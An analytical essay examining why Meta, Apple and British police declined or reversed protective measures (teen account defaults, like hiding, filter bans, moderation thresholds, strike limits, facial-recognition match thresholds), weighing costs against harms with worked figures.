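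Instagram launched Teen Accounts in September 2024. They are private by default and restrict messages to people the teenager follows or is connected to. These settings are close to what the researcher had recommended five years earlier. Existing teenage users had them by the end of the year.

### Applying H, C and B to private accounts

Meta's staff estimated that private defaults would eliminate 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day. That is about 1.97 billion a year, or roughly 1,300 for each of the 1.5 million teenagers the growth team expected to lose.

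None of the quoted documents give the two values needed to compare C and H in money, which are how much a lost teenage user was worth to Meta and how much harm the average unwanted interaction did. If each lost teenager was worth $500, including later years as an adult user, C would be $750 million. H would then exceed C if the average unwanted interaction did more than $0.38 worth of harm. At $5,000 per teenager, that threshold rises to $3.80.

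Many of these messages must have been spam that the recipient deleted immediately. Others were sexual approaches, a few of which cause severe harm. If one message in a thousand did $1,000 of harm and the rest did none, the average would be $1, which is enough to justify the measure at the lower valuation but not at the higher one. Most people would probably put the harm from the worst cases well above $1,000, so H plausibly exceeded C. Since Meta decided against the measure anyway, a demand constraint is the most likely explanation.

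The estimate of H is still uncertain. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 5.4 million interactions by sender or content. The districts multiply the figure by 365 to accuse Meta of facilitating 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". But the original estimate was for unwanted interactions in general, and some of them presumably came from other teenagers. If the account had been private, a persistent stranger might have sent a follow request or found the same teenager on another app. H should also be reduced by the value of the welcome contacts that a private account prevents.

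One employee complained that the version launched in 2021 had a "terrible impact" on teenage engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", which are Meta's measures of abuse. The districts quote this message because the employee also said that the purpose was to please regulators, who might otherwise block a planned Instagram for children under 13. The message is also the best evidence in the brief that the measure did not work. The lack of a detectable benefit could mean that private accounts do little, that the weakened version did little, or that Meta's metrics didn't capture the kind of contact that private accounts prevent. In an internal survey from July 2021, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week, so there was still a lot of harm to prevent.

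The user losses are also forecasts, made by the team with the most to lose. The loss of 1.5 million monthly users a year and the 2.2% fall in daily users come from separate estimates and cannot be added together. No one outside the company knows whether either forecast came true after 2024. Meta could have survived a 2.2% loss of teenage users spread over five years, so it could have adopted the measure.

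None of the quoted documents gives an estimate of B. The teams in favour argued that private defaults would match what parents and regulators expected, which is a real benefit to a company facing both, but the argument on the other side included a percentage. If nobody estimates how much angry regulators could harm the company, the deployer will tend to treat that harm as zero until the regulators act.

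### Break reminders and Quiet Mode

Volichenko testified that Instagram refused to turn Take a Break on by default because of its core metrics. The districts' documents fit this testimony and suggest that the refusal began earlier and went further. The team responsible could not even test a default version on new teenage users. Meta's leaders regarded it as a "one-way door", a feature that the company could not withdraw after launch because doing so would look bad.

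A company has some reason to avoid testing a protective default. It normally runs an A/B test because it can drop the change if the results are poor. But if it gives a group of teenagers a protective default, finds that they spend less time on the app and then removes the protection, it has created a document that would damage it in a future trial. The company avoids that risk by never testing the default, but then it never learns C or H. Meta's planning documents also stated that the team would disregard any version of the reminder with "material ecosystem regressions", meaning a significant loss of growth, engagement or revenue.

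Volichenko said that if a default feature caused a large fall in the metrics, several layers of managers would have had to explain it to the people above them. He also testified that leadership declined to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, according to SBS. The districts report that staff had been proposing features to limit notifications since 2017, six years before Quiet Mode launched as an opt-in setting.

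Mosseri testified that few teenagers used Take a Break because "most teens didn't want it," The Jerusalem Post reported. But teenagers who had never heard of the reminder would also have left it off. Instagram could have distinguished the two groups by turning the reminder on for everyone and counting how many turned it off, but it would not run that test. Meta's 97% figure doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only the ages at which a teenager needs a parent's permission. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who keep the reminder would be better evidence.

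According to Michigan Public, he also called the low early uptake "entirely moot" after the 2024 change. Fortune (2026) reported that he objected to the focus on a single feature when Instagram had launched many. One feature is a poor basis for judging a whole company, but the later default did not help teenagers who used Instagram in the three years before it.

The reminder's design may have been part of the problem. Questioned by Meta's lawyer, Volichenko agreed that a teenager who opens the app many times a day for short periods might have a problem and never see a reminder, because it appears only after a long session. In Ortutay's *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026), Bejar compares the opt-in setting to an airbag that a driver must switch on before every journey, but a default reminder would be just as easy to dismiss. Meta refused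 to make the reminder a default because of its metrics, but doing so might have achieved little, so the case for a demand constraint is weaker here than for private accounts.

### Hidden like counts

Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts. Mosseri announced the trial, known internally as Project Daisy, in 2019. In the prototype, people could see how many likes their own posts received, but others could not. Instagram aimed to reduce social comparison, in which people measure themselves against others and often feel worse.

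Meta's researchers found that teenagers and adults compared like counts less often when the numbers were hidden, and that users were "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves". However, Instagram's advertising revenue fell by an estimated 1%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, and time spent fell by 0.29%. Some users also missed the like counts because the counts had helped them find popular posts.

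The papers that Haugen leaked show that the researchers were more hesitant than the districts' account suggests. They tentatively favoured launching on Instagram but called it a judgment call, and part of their case was that politicians, journalists and academics had praised the idea. That praise benefited Meta, so B was not negligible.

Zuckerberg saw "something nice about not quantifying" likes but was not convinced that a complete rollout would be positive. After further tests in early 2020, Meta shelved the plan to hide likes, known as Daisy, and one document described the change as "pretty negative to FB metrics". Instagram launched hidden likes in May 2021 as an opt-in setting. Some safety staff saw the decision as a bad sign for their whole field. One wrote that if Daisy could not launch with this much research and publicity behind it, no broad change meant to improve well-being was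 likely to.

Hiding likes only for teenagers would have cost far less. Zuckerberg testified in 2026 that teenagers account for less than 1% of Meta's revenue, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. If hiding likes cost 1% of the revenue from each user, hiding them only for teenagers would have cost less than 0.01% of total revenue. This estimate applies a recent company-wide figure to an Instagram test from years earlier, and it leaves out teenagers' value as future adult customers, which is probably the main reason Meta wants them. Even if including that value made teenagers worth ten times as much, the cost would be about 0.1%.

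So demand looks like the obstacle to hiding like counts by default for teenagers. It is harder to judge whether demand was also the obstacle to doing so for everyone, because the benefits to adults were smaller. In the tests on Facebook, whose users were mostly older, hiding the counts did not reduce people's concern about how many likes they received.

### Cosmetic-surgery filters

In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that changed faces in ways that otherwise require plastic surgery, but it later withdrew the ban. Most of the 18 outside experts it consulted recommended a permanent ban. According to internal documents, the users of these filters were overwhelmingly teenage girls.

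The Tech Oversight Project quotes, from the trial transcript, a memo that gave Meta's leaders two options. Keeping the ban on the filters would reduce well-being concerns and carry no public relations or regulatory risk, but would limit growth. Lifting the ban while no longer recommending the filters would affect growth less but leave a "notable well-being risk". Mosseri and Zuckerberg both chose to lift it. The Tech Oversight Project says the ban lasted about two months, but by the districts' dates it lasted about seven, from October 2019 to May 2020.

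Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that people would rightly accuse the company of putting growth over responsibility. Margaret Stewart, a senior executive who had asked for the ban, wrote to Zuckerberg that one of her teenage daughters had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, an obsessive distress about one's appearance. She admitted that this might bias her and that hard data on causation might never come. But another executive, Jon Hegeman, feared that the ban would make Instagram less competitive in Asian markets.

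Zuckerberg defended the decision to allow the filters in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over a young woman's claim that Instagram and other apps had damaged her mental health. WYSU (2026) reported that he had considered it "paternalistic" to remove the filters, and that he described the result as a balance in which people could use them but Instagram would not recommend them. CBS News reported that he also thought the company should not create such filters itself. The free-expression argument has real force for adults but is much weaker for 13-year-olds, and a ban limited to minors would not have affected adults.

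Meta's staff appear to have guessed at the ban's effect on engagement. They reasoned that any restriction would probably reduce engagement if people went elsewhere, and the districts cite no test of how much. The case that the filters caused harm rested on expert opinion and a review of studies linking edited selfies to eating disorders and body dissatisfaction. Some of that link may run the other way, because people who already dislike their faces have more reason to alter them. Stewart argued that Meta should be cautious with minors while the evidence remained incomplete. Her argument does not require proof that the filters caused harm, but without such proof nobody can say with confidence whether demand or technique was the obstacle.

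### Meta's defence and the evidence on harm

Meta accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of using "cherry-picked quotes" to mislead. It argues that it has made countless decisions that could hurt engagement, including making all teenagers' accounts private by default, and that the full record shows it put safety ahead of growth. The 2024 defaults are good evidence that Meta will sometimes risk lower engagement, but weaker evidence that it was willing to do so in 2020, when it rejected much the same proposal.

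Meta cites a report by America's National Academies as showing that social media has no population-wide effect on teenagers' mental health. It also points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while their use of social media held steady or rose. The comparison starts in a pandemic year, so the fall may have little to do with social media. Serious harm to a small minority also might not show up in an average, although this possibility is not evidence that the harm exists.

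Meta's internal surveys found that 68% of teenage girls experienced negative social comparison on Instagram, but surveys cannot establish how much they would have experienced without it. The like-count experiments are better evidence because they isolated the effect of one change, though they measured only comparison and short-term feelings. The evidence that comparison leads to depression or eating disorders is mostly correlational. The case for private accounts depends least on this dispute, because an unwanted sexual message harms a 14-year-old regardless of its effect on national rates of depression.

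Meta's employees also worried that teenagers would move to other apps. If those apps are less safe, a protective default could do harm as well as good. For private accounts, the harm is unlikely to outweigh the good. By the growth team's own forecast, about 98% of daily teenage users would stay, so the average harm to those who left would have to be about 44 times the average benefit to those who stayed for the measure to do more harm than good. The worry is more serious for filters, because a girl who wants a thinner nose can edit the picture in another app and still post it on Instagram.

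Meta reports that teenagers moved into Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, but it does not say how large these effects were. In a survey it commissioned, 94% of American parents considered the accounts helpful, which measures approval more than safety. Critics dispute that the protections work as promised. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, argues that Meta launched them partly to persuade lawmakers that regulation was unnecessary. Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* reports that a September 2025 audit of 47 safety features Instagram had promoted for teenagers found that fewer than one in five worked as described. Meta has the records to show how much unwanted contact fell after the 2024 change and how many teenagers left. Publishing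 them would replace the two forecasts behind its 2020 decision with actual results.

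## Removal thresholds and strike limits in content moderation

Instagram's default settings limit who can contact a teenager, but what the teenager sees also depends on moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules. Much of Meta's moderation is automatic, and its staff set how confident a model must be before the system deletes a post and how many violations an account can collect before Meta suspends it. Staff can change either number without developing new technology. But each change reduces one kind of mistake and increases another, so there may be a good reason for a setting that looks indefensible.

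### From score to action

A classifier gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break a particular rule. The platform chooses a threshold, and the system deletes any post that scores above it. Many platforms also set lower thresholds for sending a post to a human reviewer or showing it to fewer people.

Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removes. Raising the removal threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. In an invented example, a platform has 1 million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules.

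| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Precision | 50% | 90% |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 8,000 | About 440 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Half of the removals at the low threshold are mistakes, though they affect only 0.8% of harmless posts. Rule-breaking posts are so rare that this small error rate among the 990,000 harmless posts produces as many wrong removals as right ones.

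The same classifier can produce the results in either column, so choosing between them needs no new technique. Moving from the high threshold to the low one removes 4,000 more rule-breaking posts and about 7,560 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if leaving up a rule-breaking post does at least 1.9 times as much harm as deleting a harmless one. Most people would probably accept that ratio for posts that encourage suicide, but not for mild insults. A better classifier, with 80% recall and 90% precision, would remove 8,000 rule-breaking posts and only about 890 harmless ones.

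The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single post. Let p be the probability that the post breaks the rules, h the harm of leaving it up if it does, and w the harm of deleting it if it does not. Deleting is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × w, which means when

p > w / (w + h)

A threshold of 0.94 is therefore right if a wrongful deletion does about 16 times as much harm as a missed violation. The formula assumes that the score is an accurate probability, which it often isn't, and that a post stays up if it isn't deleted automatically. If a human will review the post within the hour, a high threshold for automatic deletion does much less damage.

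### Self-harm and child abuse material

In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts suing Meta report its written answers, given under penalty of perjury, to questions about its classifiers. Meta gave 0.94 as the threshold score for automatically deleting posts that promote suicide or self-harm. Its classifiers for eating disorders, child sexual abuse material and the sexualization of children deleted nothing automatically, however high the score.

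Sworn answers are good evidence of the settings, but not of how many flagged posts human reviewers removed. The districts cite an internal estimate from November 2020 that Meta had about 30% of the capacity it needed to review child abuse images. As of March 2020, Instagram had an option for reporting spam but none specifically for reporting such images. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, its head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, testified that she raised this several times and was told that the option would take too much work to build and would oblige Meta to review the reports. She thought that it would be easy to build and that Meta ought to review the reports.

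In 2021, Meta's product managers acknowledged that they could lower the thresholds so that the system automatically deleted or quarantined some of this material. They decided against it because of a "high risk" of false positives, harsh penalties for child safety offences, and a lack of staff to hear appeals. In 2022, The New York Times reported a false positive at Google, which had closed the account of a father who photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. The police investigated him before clearing him, the newspaper reported.

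These reasons are much better arguments against automatic punishment than against automatic hiding. If the system had hidden a flagged image until someone checked it, without penalizing the account, an innocent user would have lost one picture for a while. Meta could also have afforded to hire more appeals staff. A demand constraint is the most likely explanation, though the case for it would be stronger if Meta had published its classifiers' error rates.

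The districts go too far when they accuse Meta of choosing the approach most likely to keep "known child pornography" on its systems. Platforms find known images by comparing digital fingerprints with those of images investigators have already confirmed. Classifiers look for new images, and a high score is only a prediction that an image shows abuse. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million reports of shared abuse images or videos to the American clearing house for such material in the last quarter of 2025.

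In 2020, Meta employees found that inappropriate contact between adults and minors was 38 times as common in Instagram's direct messages as on Facebook Messenger, yet Meta automatically removed 90 times less of it on Instagram than on Facebook. Meta already had the detection technique, though adapting it to another app takes engineering work. Short videos were a harder technical problem, but Meta could have delayed the August 2020 launch of Reels, its short-video feature. Jayakumar testified that the classifiers worked very badly on short videos and that Meta was unable to fix this before the launch.

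It is hard to say how much self-harm content got through. Meta publicly reported that it made up no more than 0.05% of views, while 6.7% of respondents to a 2021 internal survey said they had seen self-harm or a threat of it on Instagram in the previous week. The districts call the public figure misleading, and it does give a poor idea of how many people are affected, but the two figures are compatible. At the 0.05% rate, if such posts were spread evenly, someone who saw just 139 posts a week would have a 6.7% chance of seeing at least one.

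### The 17-strike rule

Jayakumar also testified that an account could collect 16 violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" before Meta suspended it at the 17th. She called that a very high limit "by any measure across the industry". The districts describe the rule as one for sex traffickers and cite an internal document with a "17x" policy for "trafficking of humans for sex". However, a solicitation strike can also go to an adult who is advertising her own services rather than exploiting someone else.

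Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed the districts' allegations and said a single flag for sex trafficking was now enough to remove an account. Stone's statement doesn't establish what the rule was while Jayakumar worked there, or how many solicitation strikes Meta allows now. Horwitz also noted that the underlying documents were not public and that Meta opposed unsealing them. The rule therefore remains an allegation, supported by a senior witness's sworn testimony and a document that outsiders could not check.

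The risk of mistaken strikes can justify a limit above one, but hardly a limit of 17. Suppose that one strike in ten is wrong and that mistakes are independent. The chance that every strike against an account is wrong is then 1 in 100 after two strikes and 1 in 1,000 after three. Even if half of all strikes were wrong, that chance would be only 1 in 32 after five. In practice, mistakes cluster, because a classifier that misclassifies one post by a sex educator will probably misclassify the next. But a high limit only delays the educator's suspension, while human review of the account after the third strike could prevent it.

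A high strike limit also makes low recall more harmful. If the system catches 40% of an account's violations, the account will on average commit more than 40 violations before its 17th strike.

The document that mentions the 17x policy calls the area "severely under-resourced given our SESTA-FOSTA liability". SESTA-FOSTA is a 2018 American law that exposed websites to lawsuits over sex trafficking. So at least some employees thought Meta was underestimating B, the benefit to the company of doing more. If the testimony is right, this is among the clearer examples of a demand constraint, because Meta could have lowered the limit without a better classifier.

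### Cross-check

Meta kept a list of accounts whose posts went to a further round of review, instead of being removed immediately, when a classifier or a moderator flagged them. In 2020, the list covered at least 5.8 million users, including politicians, celebrities and journalists. The Wall Street Journal described the programme, called cross-check or XCheck, in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen had leaked.

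The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation, examined the programme in December 2022. It found that the extra review took more than five days on average, and that the post normally stayed up during that time. It also found that the programme seemed designed more to serve Meta's business than its human rights commitments. The Board recommended hiding posts with severe violations while reviewers considered them. In 2023, Meta agreed to adopt most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part.

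A second look is reasonable in itself. The Board pointed out that Meta made about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes. Wrongly deleting a post by a journalist or an opposition leader can deprive many people of important news. But a harmful post by a celebrity also reaches more people, so in the formula above, w and h grow together and the best threshold barely moves. A large audience is a good reason to review a post faster, but not to leave it up in the meantime. A better explanation for the delay is the trouble an angry politician or advertiser can cause Meta.

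The reasoning behind the programme came up again in September 2026, when New Mexico took Meta to trial over claims that Facebook had deceived its users. Meta's longtime head of content policy testified that leaving some violating posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing a prominent account's post, according to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*. Zuckerberg denied that the list of specially treated accounts undercut Facebook's public promise to remove violating content without exception, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*.

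The jury found Meta liable, and in October a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, but news reports conflict on whether the liability covered Meta's statements about content moderation. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reported that the state had failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported 26 wilful lies, including some about hate speech and misinformation, and Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, gave a similar account. Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) also described the liability as covering content moderation. The jury may have accepted some of Meta's statements about moderation and rejected others. It was judging whether Meta had told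 the truth about its rules and did not assess the rules themselves.

### Languages with weaker classifiers

A removal threshold is no help in a language for which the deployer has no classifier. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed too many Arabic posts and left up too many violating Hebrew ones. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta later launched a Hebrew classifier.

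Meta could easily have built classifiers for Hebrew, so technical difficulty was probably not the obstacle. Technical problems mattered more in Myanmar, the subject of an earlier BSR review in 2018, where many phones displayed Burmese in a non-standard encoding that automated systems processed poorly. Cost can also be an obstacle for small languages, because collecting and labelling examples costs roughly the same whether a language has 1 million speakers or 100 million. But in a country close to mass violence, a classifier might prevent a great deal of harm even if few people speak the language.

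A company can change a threshold quickly, as Meta did after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Meta normally hid comments when a classifier rated them at least 80% likely to be hostile. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. The Oversight Board later criticized the removal of posts that informed the public about the war, including a video of the aftermath of a strike near a Gaza hospital, and linked such removals to the lowered thresholds. Meta was responding to a real surge in hateful comments, but if the classifier's scores were accurate, most comments rated near 25% would have been harmless.

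### Meta's January 2025 change

In December 2024, Nick Clegg told reporters that Meta too often removed or restricted harmless posts and penalized too many people unfairly (Heath, 2024, *Meta says it's mistakenly moderating too much*). A month later, the company announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post. It would focus automated detection on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and mostly wait for users to report the rest. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff" under the new policy.

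In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the change began. That figure alone cannot settle whether the change was good. In the invented example, moving from the low threshold to the high one would have cut mistakes by 94% but tripled the number of rule-breaking posts left up. Social Media Today made a similar objection, noting that Meta was taking much less action against bullying and harassment. It also reported a 7% reduction in proactive detection of hateful conduct, although Meta attributed some of the decline to scaling back automated detection where false positives were common, so that it could improve its models.

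Meta published its first worldwide precision figures that December. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta still counted 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, more than half a million a day in total, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

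Meta calculates precision by having reviewers label samples of its removals, with a third reviewer deciding when two others disagree. Meta acknowledges that the reviewers make mistakes and that the measurement covers most, but not all, enforcement actions. It doesn't publish recall, which is a larger gap. The nearest substitute is prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts. If a higher threshold had let through far more harmful material, prevalence should have risen.

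Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, has hardly moved for most kinds of content, which is the best evidence that the change did less damage than critics feared. The main exception is violent and graphic content. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025, and Meta said its effort to reduce mistakes was one cause. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 0.20–0.21%, or about one post every two days for someone who sees 250 posts a day. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events. In 2025 it also changed how it trained the reviewers who label samples, so the figures are not fully comparable. Prevalence also excludes posts that Meta used to forbid and now allows, because it relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender at the same time.

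Better models have since made the choice easier. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, while overall precision held steady. Meta credits the drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. This improvement is a reason not to attribute every missed post to a company's unwillingness to act. But a company with a better classifier still has to decide whether to use it to remove more harmful posts, make fewer mistakes, or employ fewer reviewers.

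### Apple's abandoned plan to detect abuse images

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known child abuse images among the photos customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would have computed a fingerprint of each photo and compared it, in encrypted form, with a list of fingerprints from child protection organizations. The system would not have judged the content of new pictures, as a classifier does. Apple would have learned nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. An employee would then have checked the images before reporting the account.

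The 30-match limit was meant to avoid wrongly flagging accounts, so it isn't directly comparable to Meta's alleged 17 strikes. A phone can hold tens of thousands of private photos, and nobody would have checked a match before the account reached the limit. Apple calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion per year. Researchers soon showed that people could deliberately create false matches by producing different images with the same fingerprint, though Apple had planned a second comparison on its servers to catch them.

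Most critics objected less to the error rate than to the precedent. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, arguing that governments would demand that it add other images, such as political ones, to the list. Apple promised to refuse. Its critics replied that Apple sells phones in nearly every country and has to obey local laws, and that before it built the system, it could at least tell governments that it had none. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, it adopted much of its critics' argument, warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

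Apple's plan could have had large benefits. Apple made 265 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2020, while Facebook made about 20 million. Apple's services probably held far more abuse material than its few reports suggest, though the gap does not measure how much Apple missed, because Facebook is a social network and iCloud is mainly private storage. Victims whose images circulated through iCloud have since sued Apple for dropping the plan.

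Apple's decision differs from Meta's because the measure might have caused serious harm. If even a few governments had used the system to find dissidents, H, the net harm prevented, could have been negative. Apple also had a commercial reason to listen to these objections, since it markets its phones on privacy. Its defenders can say that it rejected a measure that would have made the world worse, and its critics that it protected its brand at the expense of abused children. A better matching algorithm would not have resolved that disagreement. A way to prove that nobody could secretly extend the list might have, but a government could still have openly ordered Apple to extend it.

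## Match thresholds and checks in police facial recognition

Police forces choose a match threshold when they search a database of faces, and a false positive can send officers to an innocent person's home. In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold of their national search tool to reduce its bias against women and ethnic minorities. They reversed the change a month later, after forces complained that it produced fewer leads.

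### How a face search works

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as CCTV or a doorbell camera. As POST, the British Parliament's science office, explains, the software finds the face and converts it into a numerical template that describes its features. It compares this template with those in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. The system drops every photo that scores below the threshold and lists the rest from most to least similar. A trained officer compares these candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any convincing one to an investigator, who should look for other evidence before acting.

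Raising the match threshold removes wrong candidates but also some right ones. If the person in the probe image isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and a system with no threshold will still return a full list.

The number of wrong matches depends as much on the size of the database as on the quality of the software. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photos of people in police custody. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, a search of all 19 million photos returns about 19 wrong candidates on average. At one error in 100 million, the average falls to about 0.2, and roughly one search in six still returns at least one wrong candidate. Either error rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which compares a face with only one or two others.

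### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, to test the tool. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that researchers photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photos, divided evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the database and 3,914 for those whose photo was not.

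With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The first row of the table gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, at each of five thresholds. The other rows give the share that returned a wrong candidate for a person who was not in the database.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
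| Right person found | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| Wrong candidate, all volunteers | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

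At a match threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a wrong candidate as a search for a white woman. The exact ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the rate for white women is as large as the rate itself, but the gap between the groups is far too big to be chance. Searches for people under 42 also returned more false matches than searches for older people.

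The Home Office and the police refuse to say which threshold they use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests states that at the operational setting, the tool returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range, where the gaps between groups are large. If so, the "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office said the problem arises includes ordinary use.

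A false match affects someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image and usually belongs to the same group. Using a threshold of 0.70, the laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates, and Asian men 7% of the arrests but 27% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory also found that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than the software's bias.

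The real database holds 19 million photos, about a hundred times as many as the one that produced these rates. If each photo were as likely to cause a false match as those in the laboratory's database, a rate of 2.7% per search would become about 94%, and a rate of 0.2% about 19%. The true figures are probably lower, because white men account for 69% of the arrests and rarely produced false matches. The rates of zero at the 0.90 threshold don't rule out false matches, since 3,914 searches without an error are compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.08%, which could grow to about 8% in the larger database.

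The test photos were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much street footage. The laboratory warned that the best threshold may depend on image quality.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

The Home Office knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026), that the laboratory had shared draft findings with the department in March 2024. Ministers first heard of the bias that October. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published it that December.

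Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which according to the documents "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the month after making it.

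One chief constable, acting for the council, sets the threshold for every force. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that the Home Office issues no guidance on it, and that the chief constable has to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. The police lead for the database defended the return to the old setting in similar terms. According to DESIblitz, the police said they had reissued training and guidance after learning of the bias, and were confident that existing checks protected the public from it.

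The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could not test that confidence because nobody had told it about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. She called this disappointing and asked for urgent clarity. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, concluded that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. DIGIT reported that the APCC knew of nobody harmed by the bias, but said this was "more by luck than design".

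### How many of the lost leads were correct

The police have a serious argument, because a search that misses a rapist may leave him free to attack someone else. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect took about 14 days without the technology and typically minutes with it. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) credits searches of this kind with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024, shortly before the threshold changed. Neither figure shows how many of the leads lost that autumn pointed to the right person.

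Police run about 25,000 searches a month. On the published figures, the higher threshold cuts the share that return candidates from 56% to 14%, or from about 14,000 searches to 3,500. We assume, in the police's favour, that all 3,500 remaining lists contain the right person. If a share k of correct matches survives the higher threshold, the lower one would have found 3,500/k correct matches, and the rest of the 14,000 lists would have contained only wrong people.

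| Correct matches that survive (k) | Correct leads lost per month | Lists of only wrong people avoided per month |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 270 | 10,230 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| 25% | 10,500 | 0 |

The first row uses the laboratory's results for raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, which cut the share of people found from 99.0% to 91.9%. On those numbers, the change removed 38 useless lists for every correct lead it lost. Blurred street images would lower k, perhaps by a lot. The last row is hard to believe because it assumes that every list produced at the old threshold included the right person, and the laboratory found many false matches at low thresholds even in a much smaller database. If some of the remaining 3,500 lists were also wrong, the number of correct leads lost would be smaller in every row.

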